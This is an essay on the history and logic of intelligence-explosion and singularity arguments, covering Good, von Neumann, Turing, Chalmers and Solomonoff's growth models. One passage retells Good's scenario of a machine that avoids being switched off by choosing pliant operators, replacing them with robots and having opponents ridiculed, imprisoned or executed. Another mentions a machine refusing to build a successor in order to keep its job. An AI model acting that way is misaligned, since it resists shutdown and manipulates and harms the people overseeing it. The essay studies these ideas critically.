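# The Intelligence Explosion and the Singularity: Early Arguments, Their Promises and Dangers, and What They Meant by Intelligence

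## What the argument says and which words it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, driven by machines that design better machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and later writers called the transformation they expected from it the singularity. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the dangers. For decades people discussed the idea mostly outside universities, in internet forums and popular books, but it is now a practical matter for the companies that build AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reports that AI systems already help write the code for new AI systems, and that the leading companies talk about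 giving each system more of the work of designing its successor.

Without its later refinements, the argument has three steps:

1. Machines will one day surpass people at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so they will surpass people at that too.
3. They will therefore design machines better than themselves, which will design better ones still, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

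The third step rests on reasoning that Good left to the reader and Chalmers spelled out. Suppose people build a machine that designs machines better than they do. Because people built it, it is one of the machines that human designers can make. As a better designer, it can make a machine better than the best they can make, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, as long as each one actually makes the better machine it is able to make.

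The argument depends on the word "better", which covers being good at intellectual work in general, being good at designing machines, and being a good machine to have designed. The argument works only if all three rise together. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) considered this one of the argument's weakest points, because having the intelligence to do a task differs from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. His example was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had made machines much better at recognising speech but had itself been improved slowly, by people. The example is now dated, since Ord can point to AI systems that have found a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and to others that run experiments to improve AI. But the distinction is sound, and whether the two abilities go together is a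 factual question that no definition of "ultraintelligent" can settle.

### The senses of "singularity"

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it, and Chalmers separates three senses. In the loose sense, it is any process in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not computers also become faster or anything goes to infinity. In a very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

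The strict sense of "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a quantity has a finite-time singularity if it grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. Walsh gives the example of the function 1/(1−t). Its value is 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9, and 100 at t = 0.99, and at t = 1 it has no finite value. Exponential growth has no such singularity. The function 2^t doubles with every unit of time, but its value is finite at every date.

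Hardly anyone expects actual progress to become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) collected nine meanings of the term and found few writers, if any, who considered infinite progress plausible. Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models believes in it either. When a model reaches infinity at a particular date, modellers usually conclude that something they left out must take over before then, much as physicists do when their equations give infinite values. The objection that nothing physical becomes infinite is probably right, but almost nobody claims otherwise. Sandberg blamed the name "singularity" for this misunderstanding, since it makes it easy for readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

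Some of the nine meanings are hard to reconcile. One defines the singularity as the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is close to the reverse of what most people would guess. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found that authors disagreed about the causes, the timescale, and even whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans. Eden still thought the careful accounts shared three core ideas: acceleration, a break in human history, and superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level.

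### Three schools

In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the discussion by its arguments instead of its definitions. He found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because technology helps create more technology. On this view, people expect too little change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The school's strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can date future inventions, including AI, with fair precision.

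Yudkowsky calls the second school, that of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because anyone who knew what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent. By the same reasoning, anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess at its level.

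Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

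Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well after machines are supposed to surpass people. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, which implies that progress would stop following the old curve once faster minds took over the research. Those two claims also fit badly with each other, since predicting a steep rise to superintelligence means predicting something about the period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

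If the singularity is a strict event horizon, beyond which nothing can be predicted, it rules out any list of benefits and dangers as firmly as it rules out dates. A milder reading allows such a list, because we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, a weak chess player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict quite well who will win.

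The schools also differ in how much they depend on the word "intelligence". A believer in accelerating change can argue entirely from transistors or economic output, without using the word. The event horizon argument requires only that some minds are more intelligent than others. The intelligence explosion argument also requires that the sizes of improvements in intelligence can be compared, because it describes a chain reaction of improvements "of similar magnitude".

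### Finishing places and finishing times

A list of finishing places in a foot race shows who beat whom, while stopwatch times also show by how much. Suppose the first three runners take 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 seconds. Their places are evenly spaced, but the second runner finished 0.1 seconds after the first, and the third finished 3.9 seconds after the second. Nobody could work out those gaps from the places alone, or tell whether someone took twice as long as the winner.

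The same distinction appears in the theory of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out the classification that the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, equal steps from 1 to 10 do not represent equal differences in hardness. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. An object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and in Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86. On a ratio scale, such as time in seconds, ratios are also meaningful, so one duration can be called twice as long as another.

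Calling one machine more intelligent than another requires only that the two can be ranked. Calling it "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale, and calling a series of gains an "explosion" requires at least some way to compare one gain with the next. If machines can only be ranked, any numbering that preserves their order is as good as any other. Suppose a machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on until there are five. The same five machines can be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which makes progress look steady; 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which makes it look explosive; or ½, ¾, ⅞, 15/16, 31/32, which makes it appear to slow toward a ceiling of 1.

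Something like this happens with chess programs. Researchers rate them on the Elo scale, where they have improved roughly in a straight line. Ord explains that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Each fixed gain in Elo therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the same progress is roughly exponential when measured by the odds. Walsh makes the same point about intelligence in general, noting that exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale.

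Whether a quantity reaches infinity can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord compares two measures of a system's reliability, the share of tasks it gets right and the average time it runs before making a mistake. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks; at 99.9% it fails once in a thousand, and at 99.99% once in ten thousand. If it reaches 100% on some date, the average run between mistakes becomes infinite on that date, though the machine has only stopped making mistakes of one kind. Some changes of scale do preserve a singularity. If a quantity grows past every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so both have a finite-time singularity. But if a quantity merely grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not.

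Intelligence may be like a finishing place in a race, which gives only an order, or like a finishing time, which also shows how far apart the runners are. Alfred Binet, who made the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, thought his scale gave only an order. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) quotes his remark that the scale does not measure intelligence but yields "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined that phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

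Michell takes this to mean that the steps of such an order may differ in kind. One prison may be more secure than the next because of its walls, and that one more secure than a third because of its guards, in which case the steps have no common unit. He says that most psychometricians disagree and regard their tests as measurements. Temperature gives them something of a precedent. People could tell hotter from colder long before nineteenth-century physics tied differences of temperature to differences of velocity, so the lack of a proper scale today does not rule out finding one later, though this precedent does not show that every order will turn out to have one.

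### Three questions for the argument

Critics have long complained that the argument depends on the word "intelligence", which nobody has explained, and some of its supporters agree. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) accepted most of what Chalmers had written, but said that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence and so leaves open what a society of ultraintelligent beings might look like. Chalmers had at least acknowledged that the argument assumes a general notion of intelligence, and tried to restate it without that assumption.

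Opponents of the argument have often been no stricter about measuring intelligence. Walsh calls the dependence on scale a "quibble", then assumes that intelligence exists, that it can be measured and compared, and that there is some "appropriate and reasonable scale" for it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) nevertheless lists measurement among his arguments against an intelligence explosion.

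The complaint runs together three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Ord finds no consensus on what intelligence is, even among people who agree that it is real and important. Most AI research measures it by capability, the share of various tasks that a system can do. The researcher François Chollet instead defines it as the efficiency with which a system learns new capabilities, so if two systems have equal skills, the one that needed less data and computing is more intelligent. By that standard, a machine could outperform everyone at everything without being very intelligent. Textbooks offer little help, according to Eden, because they have tended to define AI by whatever tasks looked difficult but solvable at the time of writing, and chess stopped being one of those tasks long ago.

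Intelligence may be hard to compare across unlike systems. To say whether a sprinter or a marathon runner is the better runner, one must first decide how much each distance counts. Many researchers think a general factor underlies people's performance on many different mental tasks, which would make comparing people easier. But Chalmers warns that correlations found among humans need not hold among machines. A chess program that beats every grandmaster may be unable to do anything else. IQ tests may also be no use for measuring superintelligence, which Eden describes as a level at which IQ scores become meaningless.

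Whether more intelligence would produce the promised or feared effects is a separate question from how to define or measure it. People could agree on a definition and measure intelligence perfectly, and still not know whether a high score leads to cures, weapons or contentment. Chalmers expects that intelligence, depending on how it is measured, might correlate well with a capacity to calculate and less well with a capacity for wisdom, and he finds an explosion more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The effects also don't depend on an agreed definition. If each machine in a long series designed a more capable successor, and the last of them ended a disease or a war, or started one, the effects would be just as real even if people had never agreed on what to call the thing that had increased.

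## Turing, von Neumann and Good, 1949 to 1982

The fear that machines will replace people is older than the computer. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote, in *Darwin among the Machines*, that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for the human race, and that in the course of ages machines would rule. He wanted people to destroy every machine before that happened. The blogger lukeprog (2012) begins a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines with this passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. But in Butler's account machines improve only as fast as engineers can improve them, so nothing in it would set off an intelligence explosion.

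In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which lukeprog quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a "critical size" make things simpler than themselves. A press that stamps out bottle caps, for example, is far more complicated than a bottle cap. Above that size, an automaton (a machine that runs by itself) could produce others more complex than itself and with "higher potentialities", and the process could become "explosive".

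Von Neumann's argument is about growth in complexity, which is not the same as intelligence. Adding a thousand useless parts to a machine makes it more complex but no more intelligent. Producing something at least as complex as oneself doesn't require thought either. Living things crossed von Neumann's threshold long ago, and some lineages became far more complex over many generations, even though plants and worms don't understand their own design. This took hundreds of millions of years, so crossing the threshold need not make growth fast.

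Alan Turing, a British mathematician, had worked out the theory of computing machines before the war. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, he predicted that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He mainly had in mind machines that improve by learning, unlike von Neumann's automata, which build successors.

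Turing had proposed a test for thinking the year before. Good (1962) summarised it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* as the test of whether a machine can answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being. If it can, it thinks. The test can show that a machine has matched people but not how far it has surpassed them, because a machine that answered much better than any person would no longer resemble one. Turing's forecast that machines would outstrip us therefore needed a different comparison.

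The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of von Neumann, who died in February 1957. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years, published the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957* the next year. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the passage and observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not of superhuman minds. Von Neumann had imagined both machines that build more complex machines and an approaching singularity, but neither passage connects the two.

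The mathematical meaning of "essential singularity" fits the passage rather well. Arbitrarily close to such a point, a function takes almost every complex value, as e^(1/z) does near zero, rather than simply growing toward infinity. This behavior suggests unpredictability more than endless growth. However, the words are Ulam's recollection of a conversation, and either man may have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

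### Good's first versions

I. J. Good replaced complexity with intelligence and made machines the designers. For much of the Second World War he was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two men talked there about intelligent machines and played chess, which Good won. Good later cited his own 1951 book review for the idea of an explosion, but he described it more fully in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June.

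Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, mainly assessed the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine form concepts by itself. The results did not greatly impress him. He listed the choice of a good name and a lot of publicity first among Rosenblatt's contributions. Near the end, he wrote that once engineers had a good enough artificial brain, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

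Good did not say how capable a machine had to be to count as "good enough", though like von Neumann he suspected a critical size. Below that size, an artificial brain would be of little use, so people might pass almost directly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that researchers should keep working on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

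He also anticipated the complaint that nobody had said what intelligence is. He told his audience that it seems hard to imitate intelligence without accurately understanding the word, but that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. This is a fair reply, since brewers made beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. But copying a brain only brings a machine to the human level. To go further, the machine or its makers must be able to tell whether a change is an improvement.

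Good saw this difficulty too. By his definition, an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in ways that tend to serve the aim better. In "learning of type II" it improves how it makes those changes, and there can be further types above that. A machine of this kind would get better at improving itself, which is the feedback loop of the explosion inside a single machine. Good then asked how the machine could recognise that it had improved its way of classifying things. Statisticians had a formula for how well a method separates points that fall into clusters. For anything more general he wanted a measure of how simple a description is, and without one he fell back on "aesthetic pleasure".

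The lack of a measure of intelligence is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, though a smaller problem than the one the critics raise. A designer of chess programs can find out which of two programs is better by having them play each other, without defining intelligence. Someone building machines that design other machines could likewise compare them by what they produce. Such tests can guide improvement on particular tasks, but they do not combine into a single measure of general intelligence.

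In a note to his 1962 essay, Good explained that by "explosive" development in science he meant development far faster than had ever occurred in any science. This is the best clue to what he meant by an explosion. By this standard, scientific progress is what explodes, and a historian could recognise the explosion without a scale of intelligence. Comparing the speed of progress in, say, chemistry and genetics is difficult, but historians ordinarily face difficulties of this kind.

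An editor of the book in which the essay appeared objected that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make headway. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had tried for decades without decisive progress. That example now looks weak, because psychic phenomena may not exist. But the general worry remains that much greater intelligence may bring little progress on some problems, and designing better minds could be one of them.

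### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its famous form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good passes from what the machine could do to what would certainly happen in the space of a semicolon. To get from the one to the other, he needs three premises that he left unstated:

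1. The machine is a better designer than people by enough to design a machine more intelligent than itself, and not just a cheaper copy.
2. It does so, and people or machines build the new design.
3. The new machine is also enough of a better designer to repeat the step, and this continues for many rounds without the gains dwindling or the work slowing down.

Part of Good's conclusion does not depend on this reasoning. He wrote that the explosion would leave the intelligence of man far behind, but the first ultraintelligent machine would already have done so by definition. The explosion argument adds the claim that machines would soon become much more intelligent than that.

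Good's definition compares the machine with individual people ("any man however clever"), but people build complicated machines together. Suppose a thousand engineers take ten years to build the first ultraintelligent machine, which is ten thousand years of work. A machine that does the work of ten excellent engineers fits the definition because it far surpasses each of them, but it would need a thousand years to repeat the project alone, too long to make an explosion look likely. A machine that does the work of ten thousand engineers also fits, and an explosion looks likely in that case because the machine could repeat the project in one year.

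Copying could close the gap, because a thousand copies of the slower machine would also finish in a year. Good had already suggested in 1962 that machines could communicate closely enough to act as one, while human committees must rely on speech, which is slower. But at $100 million each, the price he had mentioned in his lecture, a thousand copies would cost $100 billion. The argument therefore depends on copies becoming cheap, as electronics usually have, but this doesn't follow from the definition of ultraintelligence.

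The machine might also refuse to design a better one. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment". This answers the objection about motives, but it replaces better design with greater size, and a larger machine may have problems that a smaller one did not.

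Even if each machine willingly builds a better one, the series may not explode. Time has a proper scale, so we can compare machines by how long they take to work through a fixed set of design problems. If each generation halves the time, ten generations bring it below a thousandth of the original. But if the first generation cuts the time by a half, the second cuts the previous machine's time by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on, the time never falls below about 29% of the original, even though every machine is better than its designer. Everything Good states is true in both cases. They differ in how much design ability each gain in intelligence brings. Chalmers later called the assumption that it brings enough the "proportionality thesis".

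Good did give reasons for expecting large gains, but he framed them in terms of cost. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that building a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

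The reasoning behind that figure is clearer in the 1962 essay. Good observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that its ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. He therefore expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, and for a small percentage more, engineers could build a baby Newton, educate it, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By 1965 he thought the hard part would be reaching the level of an ape rather than a lizard.

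This is a respectable argument that a small difference in brain construction can make an enormous difference in achievement, since Newton's brain was made of the same stuff as everyone else's and was not vastly bigger. It is harder to say whether another small difference would produce a similar gain beyond Newton, because evolution has provided no examples. Good considered the possibility that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an oversized business or country, which would explain why genius is allied to madness and why people are not cleverer than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that geniuses are often badly treated in their youth and that a person with a much larger head would be top-heavy. A machine doesn't have to support a head on a human body, so if Good was right, we can learn little about the limits on machines from the limits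 on human brains.

Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he allowed that if it did, the best hope of an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women. He also predicted when the machine would arrive, and all his dates passed without one. In the IBM lecture he had guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In 1962 he said 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

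### A theory of meaning

Very little of the 1965 paper is about the explosion. Most of the rest is about memory, meaning and the brain. Readers who have heard that the field's founders never explained what they meant by intelligence might hope to find an explanation there.

Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a thought corresponds to a *cell assembly*, a large set of neurons that keep one another active for about half a second. A familiar word, for example, might have its own assembly. An active assembly suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex, so one thought dominates at a time. Good added *subassemblies*, smaller and more tightly connected groups that keep firing after the assembly has broken up, typically for about ten seconds. These traces of recent thoughts help determine the next one. Two thoughts are associated largely through the subassemblies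 they share.

Reciting the digits of pi illustrates the purpose of the traces. If the brain has one assembly for each digit, the current digit is not enough to determine the next, since in 3.14159 the digit 1 is followed first by 4 and then by 5. The last six digits are enough, provided that no run of six repeats in the memorized stretch. For example, 5 follows 415926. Traces that fade one after another could record those six digits in order and so activate the right assembly.

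On this basis Good proposed a way to represent what a statement means to a particular person or machine. Its meaning lies in how it changes what that mind is likely to think next. Take any possible next thought A, and keep the preceding thoughts and the general frame of mind fixed. Good compared the probability of A after hearing the statement from a trusted source with its probability after hearing the opposite:

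log [ P(A after hearing the statement) / P(A after hearing its negation) ]

Suppose a traveller on the way to the station has a 0.4 probability of next thinking of running if told that the train is about to leave, and a 0.1 probability if told that it is not. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm, 2, is the value for "run". For the negated statement the ratio is one quarter and the value is −2, so a statement and its denial have exactly opposite meanings. The full meaning of a statement is the list of such values for every combination of next thought, sequence of earlier thoughts and frame of mind. Good rejected the more obvious comparison, between hearing the statement and hearing nothing, because it depends on what the listener already believes. A traveller who can see the guard raising the flag learns little from the announcement, but its meaning is the same.

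Good argued that brains use meanings because doing so saves space. If people could word each proposition in 100 ways and their brains stored every wording separately, linking two propositions would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links instead of one. An ultraintelligent machine would have the same reason to use meanings.

None of this measures intelligence. Good said his purpose was "not to define 'meaning'" but to consider its physical form, and his formula measures the effect of a statement on one mind. A dull mind and a brilliant one would each have a list of values, and the theory does not rank the lists. Good mentioned intelligence itself only in passing, when he remarked that some people define it as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. He needed the remark to explain why a machine must estimate the probabilities of things that have never happened.

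Good tied intelligence to a number only when he discussed attention. A brain can keep the traces of about twenty successive assemblies active, or roughly ten seconds of thought, and Good considered a span of this order essential for intelligence. He also thought the length of a sequence was a rough measure of the complexity of the concepts a mind can handle, so a machine might beat the brain by having a longer span. But he expected diminishing returns. For a given outlay on equipment, there must be a limit to the useful length, because beyond some level of complexity the network would be too small to handle the relationships between the concepts.

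The theory of subassemblies also concerns only the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and Good asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Even if the theory were correct in every detail, it would support only the claim that people can build an ultraintelligent machine, not the claim that its successors would keep improving.

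Good did not think the builders would need the whole theory. They could substitute "money and complication" for ingenuity, so that a carelessly designed network of ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one of a billion. The network would learn meanings much as a child does, through reward and correction. This part of the paper has held up better than its predicted dates. Today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks that learned language from examples and reinforcement, and their designers had no agreed theory of meaning to build in. Good was right that people can build impressive machines without first settling what meaning or intelligence is, but this does not show how far such machines can improve on themselves.

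### A megakeynes, plus or minus

Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this claim with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Good was less specific, writing that the machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", as well as the social problems that the machines themselves created.

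Since the machine would be expensive, Good tried to estimate its value. C. F. Carter had estimated the value of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world at £100 billion or more. Good thought it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a million times as much, or one megakeynes, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, about £100 million, to build it. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures the project would be worth funding even if its chance of success were one in a billion.

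But Good also says in passing that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. If the machine is equally likely to be worth plus or minus a megakeynes, its expected value is zero, and if the chance of a good outcome is 49%, the expected value is minus 20,000 keynes. The potential gain is so large that almost any spending seems worthwhile, but at that scale a small change in the odds of disaster also outweighs everything else in the calculation. Good did not estimate those odds.

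Good's most quoted sentence has a similar proviso. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Barrat complains, people who quote the sentence usually leave the proviso out. One online collection of quotations from Good ends the sentence at "need ever make". Good was partly to blame, since he left the proviso out himself when he repeated the claim in the paper's conclusions.

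Good's proviso is odd because he expects to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than asking people to work it out before they build it. The machine must therefore be docile before anyone knows how to keep it so, and if it is not, its advice about control is worthless. Good had been more direct in his 1959 lecture, where he said that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

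In the 1962 essay Good described what life with properly motivated machines might be like. Medicine would advance greatly every month. The end of disease would bring overpopulation, and efficient robots would bring unemployment, so the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they had caused. Good also answered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might be able to feel after all. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

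Here Good assumed that very intelligent machines would agree with each other, but that does not follow from their intelligence. Two excellent chess players want opposite results from the same game, even if they understand each other perfectly. What the American and Russian machines did at their summit would depend on the aims their builders had given them.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, discussed the dangers directly. He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine in the near future was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that people should already be discussing them. He called for an association to do so, and hoped that it would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued the consequences of his idea, a criticism that is fairer to the 1965 paper than to this one.

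Some people had proposed standing ready to switch off the machine's power. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good explained why this might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest that they receive good pay, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they do that of politicians.

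The comparison with politicians is apt, because ambitious people have done most of these things without being ultraintelligent. The danger Good describes requires a machine whose advice people follow and whose aims they have misjudged, but not an intelligence explosion.

Good also wondered what would remain if machines replaced people altogether. Their society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, it would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. Good gave this "zombie" world a utility of zero. He preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery and a few in luxury, because he thought their utility was negative. This comparison holds only if the machines feel nothing, and in 1965 he had left open whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical neurons. If the machines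 suffered, their world could be worse than the zombie one. Even the zombie world would be worse than any society in which people, on the whole, are glad to be alive.

By 1982 Good was less sure that people could say what aims a machine should have. In another passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years, and that people might have to solve them before they could design an adequately ethical machine. But he thought one could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the solutions. This approach has the same weakness as learning from the machine how to control it. People who cannot tell a good answer in ethics from a bad one would have to trust the machine's answer, and they could hardly know whether to trust it until they had settled some of the questions themselves.

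By 1998 Good had lost his optimism. That year, aged 82, he wrote a short account of his life for an IEEE Computer Society award, and Barrat later found a copy among his papers. Writing of himself in the third person, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He had expected in 1962 that the rival powers' machines would settle their differences at a summit, but he now thought competition between nations would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

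## Arguments from computing speed, 1985 to 2005

Good's argument required each machine to be a better designer than the one before it, but he had no scale for measuring how much better. From 1985 on, several writers avoided this problem by basing the argument on the speed and price of computers. We can say that one computer is twice as fast as another without a theory of the mind. In this version, a machine only has to do its builders' job, and then do it faster and faster, without needing to be cleverer than they are. The result is a speed explosion, which may or may not also be an intelligence explosion.

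### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of how machines can learn from data, gave the first full version. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out seven milestones, only the first of which lay in the past:

- A: the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, where he thought modern AI began
- B: a general theory of problem solving
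- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads
- E: a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields it is built for, such as mathematics and science
- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community
- G: a machine with many times that capacity

He considered B the bottleneck and thought it might take 1 to 50 years, though 2 to 25 was much more likely. C and D might follow within five or ten years, and E a few years later. Machines later learned to read almost any English text without anyone having found a general theory of problem solving. But he was right that they would have to learn the language, because it has too many nuances for people to program in.

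The milestones up to E describe what a machine can do, and F and G describe only larger amounts of the same ability. One Milestone E machine counts as one scientist, and ten thousand of them count as the whole community, which he put at several thousand creative people at most. From there on, the argument uses the number of researchers, human and artificial, in place of intelligence.

Two equations connect this number to the price of computing. Let c be the size of the research community and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

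dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows faster when more money goes into it or each dollar buys more computing. In the second, the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so computing per dollar doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size, and every two years if it is twice that size. More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing lets the same money add more researchers. The growth rate of c therefore rises with the square of c, which leads to a finite-time singularity.

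Solomonoff then guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years would cut this about a thousandfold, to $100 million in 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year on artificial researchers, c would become infinite about 11 years later. The budget matters surprisingly little. Cutting it a hundredfold, from $100 million a year to $1 million, would lengthen the wait less than fivefold, from a little over four and a half years to about 21 and a half.

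Like later modellers, he did not believe in the infinity. He doubted that computing could keep getting cheaper without technologies that nobody had yet discovered, and he admitted that his confidence in those was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He predicted only that the community would be a hundred times larger by the end of the 11 years, which he counted as Milestone G. But in his equations, c takes more than five years to double, then reaches 10 about fourteen months before the infinity and 100 about six weeks before it. Milestone G therefore falls where the equations are least reliable, although slower growth near the end might only delay it.

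Solomonoff illustrated the effect of a research community a hundred times as large by listing novelties of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and computers, and imagining them all arriving in a single year. This assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast. In an afterthought he argued that the gain would be larger still, because the parts of one big machine can share their thoughts in full detail, while scientists have to communicate by talking. Sandberg cites evidence for a much smaller gain. Under Rescher's law, the total number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the investment in science. If that law holds for machines too, exponential growth in the number of researchers would produce first-rate findings at only a constant rate.

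### The halving series

Ord and Hutter both credit Solomonoff with a simpler argument, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The idea goes back to him, but his paper does not contain this series of doublings. Hutter quotes it from Yudkowsky, who published it in his 1996 essay *Staring Into the Singularity*.

Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes researchers two years of work. Machines as able as those researchers then take over, running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. After each doubling they think twice as fast, so the next three take one year, six months and three months. The total time in years is 2, 3, 3½, 3¾, 3⅞ and so on. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the total never passes 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

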